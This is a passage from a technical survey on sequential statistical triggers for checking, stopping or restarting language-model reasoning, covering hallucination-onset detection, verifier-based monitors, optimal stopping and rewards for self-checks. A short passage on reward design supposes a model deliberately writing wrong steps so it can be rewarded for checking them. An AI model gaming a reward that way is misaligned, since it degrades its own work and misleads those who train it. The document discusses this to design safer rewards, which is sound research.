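*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes using such alarms to detect when a deployed model starts to behave differently across many conversations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies them within a single text to find the token at which a model begins to hallucinate. It uses data from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the hallucinated passages.

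In about two million tokens of training text, a token was hallucinated 0.44% of the time after a sound token and 90.7% of the time after a hallucinated one, so a hallucination lasted about 11 tokens on average. Itkin described each token by 33 numbers, including its log-probability and a measure of whether other text supports it, and estimated D at about 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 sound tokens, the shortest possible delay in detecting a hallucination is (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

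The detectors were much slower than this. The table gives their results on 943 test texts that contain a hallucination, at the same false-alarm rate. Two of the detectors judge each token separately, and the other two use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
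| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The two recurrent detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to detect an onset but caught under a third of the onsets. These delays exclude misses, so a detector that catches only the easy cases looks faster than it is. The fastest detector in the table also caught the fewest onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

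The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens is also loose, because the test texts averaged about 126 tokens and so could have roughly one false alarm each. At that rate, a detector would often trigger a pointless check before a text's first hallucination. Itkin's average with misses counts such an early alarm as a miss, and the low catch rates probably do too. This would explain why the recurrent detector with CUSUM caught 32% of onsets when limited to one false alarm per 200 tokens, but only 19% at the looser limit of one per 50.

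Itkin traces most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens to the score the network computes from the 33 numbers. The score provides only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the formula assumes that successive scores are independent, but neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94.

The score loses so much because the 33 numbers mostly become more spread out during a hallucination and shift little on average, while a running total of one score picks up mainly the shift. Neither recalibrating the score nor adding features from five extra samples of the model's output helped much. The figure of 1.3 tokens is optimistic, since several of the 33 numbers overlap from one token to the next.

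The best detector beat the linear one by 19 tokens. About 13 of those came from judging each token better, and 4.5 came from adding up evidence over time. Itkin's detectors would therefore gain more from better evidence than from a better way of adding it up.

### A similar trigger on written reasoning

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) tests a running total on mathematics. A program scores each window of 64 tokens for uncertainty, repetition and sudden changes in entropy, and compares the score with those of reference solutions at the same point. When the total gets too high, the program deletes the text back to roughly where the rise began and has the model rewrite it under settings that discourage repetition.

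A compressed model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 three times. The trigger intervened in 22.6% of attempts. It corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4%. Rewriting at random points gave 54.6%, though this comparison rewrote only 9.4% of attempts. Removing the reset at zero didn't change accuracy in the one run that tested it, so the experiment doesn't show that CUSUM itself caused the gain.

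On the harder Omni-MATH problems, accuracy stayed at about 17%. The trigger intervened in only 4.6% of attempts, although most attempts were wrong. This may be because the researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of 299 trial attempts would raise an alarm. If the model also solved only about a sixth of those problems, most of the trial attempts were wrong, and a threshold that flags only 5% of them can't catch many errors.

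### Whether errors last

Hallucinated passages in Itkin's data ended after a few tokens, but an error in reasoning usually persists beyond its own sentence because later steps use the result. Models sometimes recover, though. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5% of errors near the start of a chain of reasoning carried through to the answer, while the model corrected 29.3% and bypassed the other 37.2%. Of the errors near the end, 22.5% carried through. The paper attributes much of this difference to the difficulty of the tasks.

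A bypassed error is still in the text, so it lowers the repair gain but not the probability of error. A corrected error does lower that probability. If the model corrects an existing error with probability s at each step, the first part of the update becomes

q = p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·r.

Without evidence, p then levels off at r/(r + s) instead of approaching 1. If r is 0.02, p levels off at 29% when s is 0.05 and at 17% when s is 0.10. When s is 0.10, length alone therefore never triggers a check at a 20% threshold. Length is a weaker reason to check a solution when the model is better at catching its own mistakes.

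### Where errors begin

The theorem also assumes that r is the same at every step. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 85% of failure onsets occurred in the first 30% of the reasoning. The study covered one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on two sets of competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each paragraph as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. An onset was an invalid paragraph directly after a valid one. In 43.5% of the attempts analysed, only one paragraph was invalid. The reasoning after an error was often locally coherent but relied on a wrong premise.

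Part of this concentration may come from measuring position as a share of total length. Failed attempts were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the error. Suppose an error is equally likely to begin at each of the first 30 steps, and every attempt with an error runs to 100 steps. Every error then begins in the first 30% of the attempt, even though the error rate was constant up to that point.

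If first errors really are concentrated in the early steps, checks should come earlier. For example, if 64% of 50-step solutions contain an error, and 85% of the first errors occur in the first 15 steps, the chance of going wrong is about 5% per step in those 15 steps and 0.7% per step afterwards. Without evidence, the probability of error then passes 20% at step 5 instead of step 12.

Other tasks show other patterns:

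- *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 runs by AI research agents that contained an error, and 68.1% first went wrong at their first use of a tool. This is partly because a tool call is usually the first thing of substance that these agents do.
- *seqBench* (2025) found that errors come earlier when the whole problem requires a longer chain of reasoning, so r can depend on what lies ahead as well as on the current step.
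- Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found the opposite of an early peak in tasks where a model has to track an exact state through many operations. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time at a depth of 10 operations and 34% at 30. An error rate that starts near 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step fits these figures.

With Guo and colleagues' rates, the probability of error passes 20% at step 9 if there is no other evidence. They inferred the rates from final accuracy and didn't observe when each error began.

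The update still works when r varies, if a developer uses labelled examples to estimate r separately for each part of a solution. But the proof of a single fixed threshold no longer applies, because the value of waiting then depends on the step number as well as p.

### When the evidence arrives

The calculation for step 11 assumed that the detector was equally likely to flag the step where the error began and any step after it. Some signals respond mainly to the step where the error begins. Zhu and colleagues found a sharp rise in entropy there, which fits the results of Jiang and colleagues on root errors. If the detector flags 50% of steps where an error begins but only 5% of all others, a flag at step 11 raises the probability of error to 30% instead of 71%. A program that used the ordinary update with such a signal would greatly overstate the risk.

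Other evidence comes late, because the first visible inconsistency can lie several steps after its source (*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, 2026). L then stays near 1 for a while after the mistake, which adds a delay that no rule can remove. The check also has to look further back than the step that triggered it. Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid paragraph of failed attempts and had the model try several new continuations. At least one reached the right answer in just over 20% of cases, but a trigger would first have to locate that paragraph.

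Successive flags from one detector can overlap, as flags from different detectors can, so L for each step must be calculated given all the earlier evidence. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to such data in 1998, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). With L calculated this way, CUSUM remains close to the best possible rule when false alarms are rare, provided the evidence accumulates at a steady average rate.

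### Limiting false alarms over a whole attempt

A developer may want a limit on false alarms that holds without an estimate of r, however often a program checks the evidence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) builds a test with such a limit from the scores that a verifier, such as a process reward model, gives to each step. The test assesses whether the final answer will be wrong and doesn't estimate when an error began.

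After each step, the method computes a ratio M, which is how many times more likely the scores so far are in failed attempts than in successful ones. In successful attempts, M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. This bound is an example of Ville's inequality. A program that raises an alarm when M reaches 20 therefore interrupts at most 5% of successful attempts, even if it checks M after every step and the scores depend on one another. To limit interruptions to a fraction α of successful attempts, the alarm level is set at 1/α.

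M is also the posterior odds of failure divided by the prior odds. If 30% of attempts fail, M = 20 means a 90% probability of failure. This is far above the running example's checking threshold of 20%, so a trigger that follows the 5% limit would skip many worthwhile checks.

The guarantee requires the exact ratio, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it by training a simple classifier for each step on a few hundred finished attempts with known outcomes. They then record the highest M reached by each successful attempt in a separate set, and place the alarm level above nearly all of these values. For a 5% limit, their settings require at least 116 successful attempts in that set. The method also requires new attempts to resemble the old ones.

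On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the calibrated test with a limit of 40% stopped 31% of successful attempts and caught 78% of failed ones. Applying the same 40% level directly to the verifier's score caught 84% of failed attempts but stopped 60% of successful ones. On MATH, ending every flagged attempt reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. A check would do less harm, since the model could continue afterwards.

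The limit applies to successful attempts and not to alarms, so most alarms can still be false when failures are rare.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever the verifier's score falls below a single threshold set from past attempts. On MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, this rule did about as well as E-valuator and flagged wrong solutions earlier, after about half of their steps. The delays again count only the solutions that each method caught. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions, though the calibrated version did not.

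The simple rule uses only the latest score, which may be enough. A process reward model evaluates the whole solution up to the current step, so its latest score can already reflect the earlier ones. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, monitors using the process reward model caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those using the lowest token log-probability in each step caught about half.

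## Where a single fixed threshold on the probability of error is not enough

A constant threshold is the best rule for a single check, and Shiryaev's alarm also uses one. Both results assume that acting has the same consequences at every step. In a long solution, some errors are easier to repair than others, and continuing is more promising at some steps than at others. It can therefore be right to stop at one step and continue at another, even when the probability of error is the same.

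### Two answers that are equally likely to be right

In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove this for the decision to stop reasoning and answer. In their setup, a right answer scores 1 and each further token subtracts λ.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model is equally likely to be in either of two states. In both, its current answer has a 5% chance of being right. In the first state, one more token leads to the right answer, while in the second the model would write eight more tokens and still be wrong.

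| State | Stop now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| One token from the right answer | 0.05 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Eight tokens from a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 |

The best policy continues in the first state and stops in the second, which earns (0.90 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475 on average. A rule that compares the chance of being right with a fixed threshold must treat both states alike, because that chance is the same in both. It earns 0.05 if it always stops and (0.90 − 0.80)/2 = 0.05 if it always continues, so no fixed threshold earns more than 0.05, even though the 5% estimate is perfectly accurate.

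Ehab and colleagues use this construction to prove that the best policy can earn any number of times as much as the best fixed level. This ratio exaggerates the policy's advantage, because it grows only as the fixed level's earnings shrink towards zero. If the current answer has a 0.1% chance of being right and the second state wastes nine tokens, the ratio rises from 9.5 to about 450, but the difference in earnings grows only from 0.425 to about 0.45.

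The best policy also requires telling the two states apart. If nothing in the text or in the model's internal state distinguishes them, every rule yields 0.05. The fixed threshold does badly because the probability of being right leaves out information about what would happen next.

### Equal doubt about two steps

A fixed threshold on the probability of error can fail for the same reason as a fixed cut-off on confidence: steps differ in repair gain, the improvement expected from a check. Suppose 100 steps from separate problems each have a 40% probability of error, so a fixed threshold would have the model check all of them or none. In 50 of them, the doubt is about a calculation, which takes little computation to redo and is easy to correct. In the other 50, the doubt is about the choice of method, so a check means solving much of the problem again and is unlikely to improve the result.

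| Doubt about | Repair gain b | Damage h | Cost c | Net gain per check | Checking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calculation | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | +0.19 | 11% |
| the method | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.19 | never check |

Checking all 100 steps has no net benefit over checking none, but checking only the calculations has a net benefit equal to 9.5 correct answers. A single threshold on the probability of error can't select only the calculations, because all the steps have the same probability of error.

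The formula for one check still gives the right decision here, as long as b, h and c are estimated for each step. Estimating them requires a signal like the one from Kumaran and colleagues' probe, which partly predicted which of a model's corrections would succeed.

### Comparing an action with what comes later

The general method for such decisions is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For stopping to answer, Ehab and colleagues write it as

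V(s) = max{A(s), E[V(s′) − λ·n]}.

Here s is the current state (the problem and everything written so far), A(s) is the chance that the current answer is right, s′ is the state after one more step, and n is the number of tokens in that step. V(s) is the value of the better option, either stopping now or writing one more step and then acting as well as possible. The model should stop when A(s) is at least as large as the value of continuing (the second term), which changes with the state.

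For checks, the two options are to write the next step or to check first:

W(s) = max{E[W(after the next step)], E[W(after a check)] − c}.

W is the expected final result minus the remaining computation, and the state now also includes the evidence about errors and the number of checks left. If the number of steps is limited, we can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step.

Suppose a model is working through a batch of separate problems and has one check left for all of them. The check is the one from the running example, with b = 0.30, h = 0.05 and c = 0.02, so using it when the probability of error is p gains 0.35p − 0.07. In each later problem, p is equally likely to be 10% or 60%.

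On the last problem, an unused check has no value, so the threshold is 20%. With one more problem to come, there is an even chance of meeting a step that is 60% likely to be wrong, where the check would gain 0.14. Saving the check is therefore worth 0.07, and using it now is better only if 0.35p − 0.07 exceeds 0.07, which requires p above 40%.

| Problems still to come | Value of keeping the check | Checking threshold now |
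|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 55% |

A model with one check left should use it on a step with a 45% probability of error if one problem remains, but not if two do. If it had a check for every problem, the threshold would stay at 20% throughout.

If k is the value of keeping the check and v is the value of the current answer compared with an ordinary one, the condition becomes

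p > (h + (c + k)/v)/(b + h).

The threshold therefore depends on the remaining budget through k, on the stakes through v, and on how repairable the step is through b. When one problem remains after the current one, doubling the value of the current answer lowers the threshold from 40% to 27%.

The formula is this simple because the problems are separate. Within one solution, the model's current findings also change what a later check could achieve, so k depends on p.

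### The value of waiting

Davidov and colleagues propose a rule for giving up that is already forward-looking, because it compares r, the value of giving up, with the chance that the finished answer will be right. If that chance is known exactly, the rule never does worse than deciding once whether to give up, before the model writes anything.

They also prove an upper limit on the gain over always finishing:

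α₁·r + (α − α₁)·L.

The model gives up on a question as soon as its chance of success falls below r. It gives up on a share α of questions, including a share α₁ before it has written anything, and a single token can change the chance of success by at most L. Suppose r is 0.3, L is 0.05, and the model gives up on 10% of questions at once and another 20% later. The gain is then at most 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.04. The later exits add little because the chance of success is still within L of r when the model gives up.

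But giving up immediately can be a mistake. Suppose r is 0.3 and the chance of success is 0.25. The next step will raise that chance to 0.75 one time in three and otherwise lower it to zero. Under the rule, the model gives up now and earns 0.30. If it waited one step and gave up only after the bad result, it would earn an average of 0.75/3 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.45. In their theorem comparing the rule with one that decides at a fixed later point, Davidov and colleagues account for this by subtracting an "expected recovery surplus", which is 0.15 in this example.

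Another theorem shows that the rule is the best possible if the underlying model is already optimal and is not penalized for departing from a reference model. This condition removes the difficulty, because such a model correctly answers every question that has an acceptable answer. Its chance of success never changes as it writes, so waiting provides no new information. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a model that makes mistakes.

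In the experiments, the rule beat every competing method, whatever share of attempts the model gave up on. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 43% right when it answered everything. When it gave up on 90% of the attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best competing method. An estimator trained on school word problems worked nearly as well on the olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems.

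Waiting may still matter despite these results, because the competing methods that waited did so for only 20 tokens on the school problems and 100 on the olympiad ones. Davidov and colleagues call both choices arbitrary. They also name the constant r as a limitation, since a question the model has nearly solved is worth continuing even at moderate confidence.

### When a high probability of error is a reason not to check

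A model that doubts its reasoning can also discard the attempt and start again. When it makes such decisions repeatedly, the best policy can look strange.

Ross (1968), in *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, studied a machine that makes one item per period and can go out of order without anyone noticing. The report became a journal paper in 1971. In each period the operator chooses between three actions:

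- making an item without inspecting it, which costs C if the machine is out of order and nothing otherwise,
- making an item and inspecting it, which costs I and reveals the machine's condition,
- overhauling the machine, which costs R and puts it back in order.

In Ross's example C is 4, I is 6, R is 10, and a working machine has a 10% chance of going out of order each period. With eight periods left, the best action depends on the probability that the machine is out of order:

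| Probability of being out of order | Best action |
|---|---|
| below 40.4% | make an item without inspecting |
| 40.4% to 48.9% | make an item and inspect |
| 48.9% to 52.1% | make an item without inspecting |
| above 52.1% | overhaul |

The third row is surprising. At 50%, making one more item without inspecting costs 2 on average. The probability then rises to 55%, which is high enough to justify an overhaul in the next period. An inspection would cost 6 and might avoid an unnecessary overhaul, but that chance isn't quite worth the price.

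Ross proves that, for a machine with two conditions and discounted future costs, the best policy never needs more than these four ranges in this order. Inspection is confined to one unbroken range, but the range for carrying on without inspection can split in two. This corrected Girshick and Rubin's 1952 claim that three ranges were enough for a similar machine. Taylor had published the first counterexample in 1965. *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* later proved that four ranges are also enough for a wider class of deteriorating machines. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* allows for imperfect observations and gives conditions under which the best policy for a two-condition machine is simpler.

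If we treat an item in Ross's example as a reasoning step, an inspection as a check and an overhaul as a fresh attempt, the rule "check whenever the probability of error exceeds a threshold" fails when that probability is very high. The model should then start again, because a check probably wouldn't change that decision. The extra range in which the model should carry on without checking matters much less. At a 50% probability of error, the expected total cost in Ross's example is 19.13 without inspection, 19.18 with inspection and 19.22 with an overhaul, so a developer could ignore this range and lose almost nothing.

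Inspection can also be pointless at every probability. If future costs count almost as much as present ones, an overhaul in the example avoids ten bad items on average, which would have cost 40 in total. If an overhaul costs more than 40, the operator should never overhaul, and so has no reason to inspect.

The comparison with reasoning isn't exact. Ross's inspection is always accurate and repairs nothing, whereas a model's check can be wrong but can also fix some errors. An overhaul also costs the same at any time, but starting again discards more work the longer the model has been writing, so the probability of error at which a model should start again probably rises with the length of its solution.

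### OS-Pruner against fixed cut-offs

In practice nobody knows the value of continuing, so Ehab and colleagues built OS-Pruner, a program that learns from examples when to stop. They had three models work on competition problems from a set of about 40,000. They cut each solution off after every paragraph, made the model answer immediately, and graded the answer. They then trained a small addition to each model to choose stopping points that maximise accuracy minus a penalty of λ for each token.

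Researchers compared OS-Pruner with classifiers that stop the reasoning when a score passes a fixed level. One classifier has the same network as OS-Pruner but predicts only whether the current answer is right. Another, FlashThink, uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient.

Their summary score is the share of tokens saved, plus three times any relative gain in accuracy or minus seven times any relative loss. The published scores don't follow this formula. They match a milder penalty of five times the loss in percentage points, and the difference is large when the starting accuracy is low. The table applies the stated formula to their full results, using the best setting of each method. A model that is never interrupted scores zero.

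| Model | Problems | OS-Pruner | Same network, fixed cut-off | FlashThink, fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| | AIME | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| | AIME | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| DRPO-7B | GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
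| | MATH-500 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| | AIME | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

OS-Pruner beats every classifier in six of the nine rows according to the published scores, but in only three, with a tie in one more, according to the stated formula. It still has the highest average for each model.

The same-network classifier is the fairest test of the theory, because it differs from OS-Pruner only in its training goal. OS-Pruner beats it in all six rows for GSM8K and MATH-500, often by a factor of two or more. This is good evidence that learning directly when to stop helps. FlashThink's lead on GPT-OSS-20B suggests that judging the current answer more accurately can matter just as much.

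The same-network classifier does better on AIME because it hardly ever stops, while OS-Pruner stops too soon. Even with λ set to zero, which removes the penalty for using tokens, OS-Pruner cut the reasoning by 6% to 11% and lost 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. With no such penalty, a policy that knew the true value of continuing would not have stopped when that lowered accuracy.

OS-Pruner's lead also depends on forcing the model to answer immediately. When the DeepSeek model could keep thinking in its answer, OS-Pruner saved 34.3% of tokens and FlashThink saved 34.2%, both at an average accuracy of 73.1%. At the highest λ on AIME, the reasoning shrank from about 9,900 tokens to 3,600, but the answer grew from about 370 to 5,200.

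### When a simple token limit is enough

A stopping rule that adapts to each question should also beat one that ignores the question. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested this in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* by comparing a learned rule with a token limit, which cuts off every solution at the same length and makes the model answer.

The learned rule, LearnStop, has the model give a trial answer at up to 14 points in its reasoning. At each point, the rule uses eight measurements to estimate whether stopping is safe. These include the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in the trial answer and whether that answer has changed. The study also tested rules that stop when a single signal, such as confidence, passes a fixed level. Each rule was set on labelled questions so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of all questions would get a wrong early answer when full reasoning would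 have answered correctly.

The table shows the share of tokens saved for six of the 15 combinations of model and question set. MATH-500 and GSM8K require free-form answers, and the other three sets are multiple choice.

| Questions and model | Token limit | Single signal | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 9.0% | 29.1% |
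| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

LearnStop saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the token limit on free-form mathematics with the two Qwen3 models. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, the token limit saved more on average with all four models. Calibrated cut-offs on single signals did worse than the token limit in 13 of the 15 combinations.

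Single signals do so badly because models are sometimes very confident in wrong answers. Suppose that in 60 of 1,000 questions the model is very confident in a wrong trial answer that further reasoning would correct. Stopping at that confidence would leave those 6% of questions wrong, which exceeds the 5% limit. The cut-off therefore has to be higher, and then the model stops early on few questions. A token limit shortens every long solution, whatever the model's confidence.

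The token limit does well on MMLU-Pro largely because full reasoning gets 18% to 41% of the questions wrong. Stopping early on those questions loses nothing, and the limit stops every one that runs past it. On free-form mathematics with the Qwen3 models, full reasoning gets only 3% to 8% wrong, and the point at which the answer settles varies widely between questions, so signals from each question are more useful.

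LearnStop did better on two other multiple-choice sets, AQuA and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), so the format isn't the explanation. Full reasoning gets more than a third of the GPQA-Diamond questions wrong, but a tenth of its correct answers settle only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A single token limit has to be long enough for these answers, so it saves few tokens on the other questions.

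Dong and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a rule should estimate what more reasoning would achieve. They trained the same classifier with two labels. The first was whether the trial answer was right, and the second was whether stopping was safe, either because the answer was right or because full reasoning would be wrong anyway. The second label saved 3.6 to 9.7 points more on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 and also did better with all four models on MMLU-Pro, although the first was better in three other combinations. The equivalent label for a trigger would be whether a check changes the final result, which requires running the model both with and without the check.

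Which rule is better also depends on the tolerated risk. As the limit on lost questions rose from 5% to 20%, the better rule changed at least once in eight of the 15 combinations. In their work on risk control, Wang and colleagues likewise found that no single signal was the most efficient at every level of risk.

LearnStop's advantage also depends on the cost of its trial answers. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3, LearnStop with all 14 trial answers lost its advantage once resending a token of earlier text cost 2.6% to 7.9% as much as generating one. Dong and colleagues put this cost at about 25% for an ordinary commercial service that doesn't store the earlier text.

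Using labelled questions from the same task to choose between the token limit and LearnStop avoided most of the bad results. When resending text was free, this saved 23.7% of tokens on average, compared with 20.5% for always using the token limit and 22.7% for always using LearnStop.

Neither rule transferred safely to other tasks. When Dong and colleagues applied the rules to a different question set without adjusting them, each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, rules set on GSM8K lost more than a fifth of the questions on MATH-500. Adjusting the level using questions from the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in every case.

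That adjustment requires at least 59 labelled questions, even if the rule loses none of them. A rule that loses 5% of questions on average has a 0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1% chance of losing none of 58, and the chance falls below 5% only at 59. The 30 problems of AIME 2025 are therefore too few to certify any early stopping rule at this level.

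## Training a model to start its own checks

Most of the triggers described so far are separate programs that read a score and interrupt the model. A developer can instead train the model to start its own checks, which lets it use evidence from its internal state that never appears in token probabilities. The model then has to learn how likely an error is and how likely one must be before a check is worthwhile.

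### Setting a threshold with a reward

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a level t, subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and still giving zero for "I don't know".

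If a is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

a − (1 − a)·t/(1 − t).

The average score from answering is positive when a·(1 − t) > (1 − a)·t, which simplifies to a > t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

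A reward for checks can work in the same way. Let τ be the checking threshold and p the probability of error. The model gains one point for checking a wrong step, loses τ/(1 − τ) points for checking a correct one, and gets zero for continuing without a check. The average reward for checking is p − (1 − p)·τ/(1 − τ), which is positive when p > τ. In the running example τ is 0.20, so the penalty for checking a correct step should be 0.25 points. For Theron's Llama with the instruction to re-examine, the penalty should be about 1.4 points.

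If a model earns a point for checking a wrong step, it could write wrong steps on purpose and then check them. It is safer to subtract a point when the model leaves a wrong step unchecked and give nothing when it checks one. The difference in reward between checking and carrying on stays the same, so the threshold does too, but the model no longer gains by making mistakes.

Both versions need a label for every step. A simpler reward gives one point for a right final answer and subtracts c for each check. On average, a check then changes the reward by p·b − (1 − p)·h − c, as in the original rule, even when b and h vary between steps. But the reward is noisy. In the running example, at a 40% probability of error, a check raises the chance of a right answer from 58% to 67%, a gain of 0.07 after subtracting c. It would take about 380 attempts with a check and 380 without for that gain to reach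 twice its standard error. If the developer leaves out c, the reward favours checking at any probability of error above 14%.

These rewards help only if the model has evidence that distinguishes wrong steps from right ones. If it can't tell them apart, its best policy under a 20% threshold is to check no steps when 5% are wrong and every step when 30% are wrong. Training can teach the model to use a weak internal signal, like the one Kumaran and colleagues found after a model had answered, but that signal helps much less against false beliefs.

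Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions, so that one model can serve users with different needs. Testers can then compare the model's accuracy and error rates at several values of t to see whether it follows the stated threshold. A prompt could likewise state how much time or computation a check takes and how valuable a right answer is.

### A token that starts backtracking

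In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained models to write a special token when the last step was bad. One of their tasks is Countdown, where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. To make 62 from 2, 39, 45 and 10, a correct solution is 45 − 39 = 6, 10 × 6 = 60 and 2 + 60 = 62. A training example for backtracking contains the first of these steps, then a bad step (39 + 6 = 45, which uses 39 twice), then the token. The model is trained on everything in the example except the bad step, so it practises writing the token after a mistake but not making the mistake.

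Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions and half were backtracking examples. When the trained model plays, a program samples several continuations and keeps those without the token. It can also return some of the others to the step before the mistake and let the model try again. Finally, it picks the candidate the model gives the highest probability.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B on targets that weren't in the training data.

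| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions, one attempt | 28.9% |
| Trained with the token, one attempt | 27.1% |
| Separate reward model picks the best of 8 attempts | 40.7% |
| Token filters 8 samples, no backtracking | 67.4% |
| Token filters 8 samples, one round of backtracking | 68.0% |
| Token filters 32 samples, one round of backtracking | 73.8% |

Training with the token didn't improve results when the model made only one attempt. Nearly all of the gain came from using the token to discard bad candidates, so the model had learned a useful sign of error. Going back to repair those candidates added only 0.6 points with 8 samples.

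The second task was finding the shortest path through a maze. On 30-by-30 mazes, single attempts succeeded 50.8% of the time after ordinary training and 83.0% after training with the token. The reported token ratio was 11.5%. If this is the share of attempts that contained the token, about a third of the failed attempts contained no warning.

Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on the correct solutions the search had found, and repeated this twice. On the larger mazes, single-attempt accuracy rose to 95.6% and the token ratio fell to 0.3%. On Countdown, single-attempt accuracy reached 79.6% with an average of 34 tokens, compared with 72.8% and 355 tokens for the search with 16 samples. Recognising errors therefore helped most by producing better training data, after which the model needed few checks. The method depended on a program that could tell which solutions were correct.

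The training errors were wrong arithmetic, broken rules and dead ends. In Countdown, a program can try every combination, so it can label a dead end even when the step looks sensible. Ordinary mathematics problems can't be searched exhaustively like this. A developer who fills the training data with planted arithmetic slips will mostly teach the model to notice arithmetic slips. Taking the plain average of 60 and 40 involves no arithmetic slip, so a model trained this way would probably write it and carry on.

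### Rewarding the right verdict

In *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model checks its answer after every attempt, and tries again only if it rejects the answer. So it learns when a check should lead to a new attempt, but it doesn't choose when to check.

Training began with 3,100 to 4,600 examples built from each model's own failed attempts, with more failed attempts for harder problems. The verdicts in these examples come from checking an answer without solving the problem again. For "27 increased by twice a number is 39", the model puts the answer 6 back into the question and finds that 27 + 12 is 39. This can catch a mistake that solving the problem again in the same way would repeat.

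The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They tried two rewards on about 10,000 problems. One gave +1 or −1 for the final answer only, and the other did so for every attempt and every verdict. The break-even error rates, for judging and retrying together, follow from the other two columns.

| Model | Training | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even error rate |
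|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | examples only | 20.0% | 8.4% | 30% |
| | plus reward for every verdict | 22.2% | 5.4% | 20% |
| | plus reward for the final answer | 19.6% | 3.9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | examples only | 6.5% | 2.0% | 23% |
| | plus reward for every verdict | 12.2% | 1.5% | 11% |
| | plus reward for the final answer | 13.6% | 1.0% | 7% |

Both rewards helped both models. Models trained with the final-answer reward changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because that reward sets a better threshold for rejecting an answer. A reward for correct verdicts favours rejecting any answer that is more likely wrong than right. But if an answer has a 40% chance of being right and a new attempt would succeed only 20% of the time, the model should keep the answer, and only the final-answer reward favours doing so.

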